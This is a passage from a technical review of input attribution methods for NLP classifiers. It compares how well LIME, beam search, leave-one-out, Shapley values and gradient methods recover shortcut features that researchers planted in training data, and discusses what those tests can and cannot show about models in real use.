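- **Replacements:** systematic changes to common words. Articles become "the" in positive texts and "a" in negative ones, forms of "be" become "are" or "is", and punctuation marks become commas or full stops.

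Each alteration had a version that marked both labels and one that marked only positive texts. The table shows precision:

| Method | Short, both | Short, one | Long, both | Long, one | Replaced, both | Replaced, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
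| Shapley values | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Gradient length | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Random order | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Beam search, LIME and leave-one-out all found the short additions perfectly. Beam search clearly led only on sentences added to one class, and that lead depends on the measure. LIME's normalised rank on those sentences was 0.32, better than beam search's 0.38, so LIME covered the whole sentence sooner, even though it ranked fewer of the sentence's words at the very top.

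Zhou and Shah explain the pattern by the texts that deletion can produce. When only positive texts have an added sentence, deleting it leaves a text that looks exactly like a negative one. The classifier's confidence then drops sharply, which is what the search is designed to find. When both classes have added sentences, deleting *Surely recommend it!* leaves a text with no added sentence. Deletion cannot replace that sentence with *Not worth the money!*, so the search never compares the two classes.

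Replacements have the same problem. The positive version of the film review would be *The plot are thin but the cast are truly superb,* and the negative version *A plot is thin but a cast is truly superb.* Deleting the planted words from the positive version leaves *plot thin but cast truly superb*, which belongs to neither class. The classifier has had little or no training on such texts, so its output may be arbitrary. Zhou and Shah did not test training on incomplete texts, which could help because the classifier should then learn to give a probability near 0.5 when the planted words are missing.

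The test itself also lowers the scores, because it counts every word of an added sentence as a right answer. The classifier can probably recognise *Surely recommend it!* from one or two words, so a method that ranks "it" low might be describing the model correctly. Likewise, any one of the five replaced tokens in the review is enough to reveal the label. Leave-one-out does worst on replacements, as expected when the planted words are redundant. The combinations that Bastings and colleagues planted are a stricter test because the model needs both tokens.

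### Weaker shortcuts and larger models

Real shortcuts rarely determine every prediction. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name only in positive film reviews and another's only in negative ones, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on data in which 0.3% of the reviews contained a planted name. Replacing the original actor's name with the misleading one lowered accuracy by 33 points on average, so the model relied heavily but not completely on the names.

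The researchers tested whether each method gave higher scores to the planted name than to a random name in the same review. LIME separated the planted and random names better than integrated gradients did. The researchers' own method, which traces the contributions of selected attention heads back to the words, was about as good as LIME on one measure of separation and better on another. It needs one forward pass, while LIME used 3,000. But they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same planted names, so it needs testing on other kinds of shortcut.

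In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six language models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained worked examples of an unstated rule. In one task, *aa → aaaa* and *hh → hhhh* fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters", and only *vvv → vvvvv* ruled out doubling. A good explanation should rank that example among the top two of ten, which a random ranking would do 20% of the time.

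Leave-one-out, which blocked attention to one whole example at a time, generally did best. Among the gradient methods, gradient length tended to be the best and integrated gradients was the worst. On Gemma-2-2B, a zero baseline worked better than a padding baseline in all six tasks. Gradient methods also tended to get worse as the models got larger, so a method's success on a small model is weak evidence that it will work on a large one.

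Leave-one-out still often missed the deciding example, because a model with a strong default rule could answer correctly without it. On one task, Gemma-2-2B found the right answer without that example 98% of the time under one rule and 0.5% of the time under the other. When the model's default rule was correct, removing the deciding example changed little, so leave-one-out gave the example a low score. Ye and colleagues count this as an error, but the example may have had little influence on the model's answer even though the task requires it.

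These tests also give researchers an advantage over developers, because the researchers know where to look. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) comes closer to a developer's position, using classifiers that take both images and text. It measures how much each prediction depends on the image, the text and their interaction, then flags predictions where this pattern is unusual for the model. A planted line beginning "Site:" raised the text's share of the importance from 41.2% to 72.9%. At one threshold, the method detected 81.0% of text shortcuts, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on two datasets. The test groups were small, with only 10 or 15 inputs each before filtering.

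### From the planted rule to the model in use

Planted rules provide evidence that sufficiency and comprehensiveness cannot, because a search can calculate and optimise a removal score but cannot optimise precision without knowing which words the researchers planted. Sarpong and Commey value the protocol because it establishes what the model relies on, while passages marked by people show only what people consider relevant.

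But the results describe a model trained on altered data. Madsen and colleagues argue that these results cannot be applied to the original model and dataset, because Bastings and colleagues found that faithfulness depends on both. The planted rules are also simple and concern specific words. A classifier for SNLI might instead rely on how much two sentences overlap, which highlighted words would reveal poorly even if every score were correct.

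Developers can reduce the gap by running the test on their own data and type of model, which Zhou and colleagues recommend doing before interpreting the real model. For a BERT classifier that might have learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", the most relevant test would plant a rule that needs several tokens in a particular order. Gradient length, LIME and whichever search method the developer plans to use would be obvious candidates to include. None of these planted-rule experiments included Parallel Local Search, so its advantage on removal scores has not yet been checked in this way.
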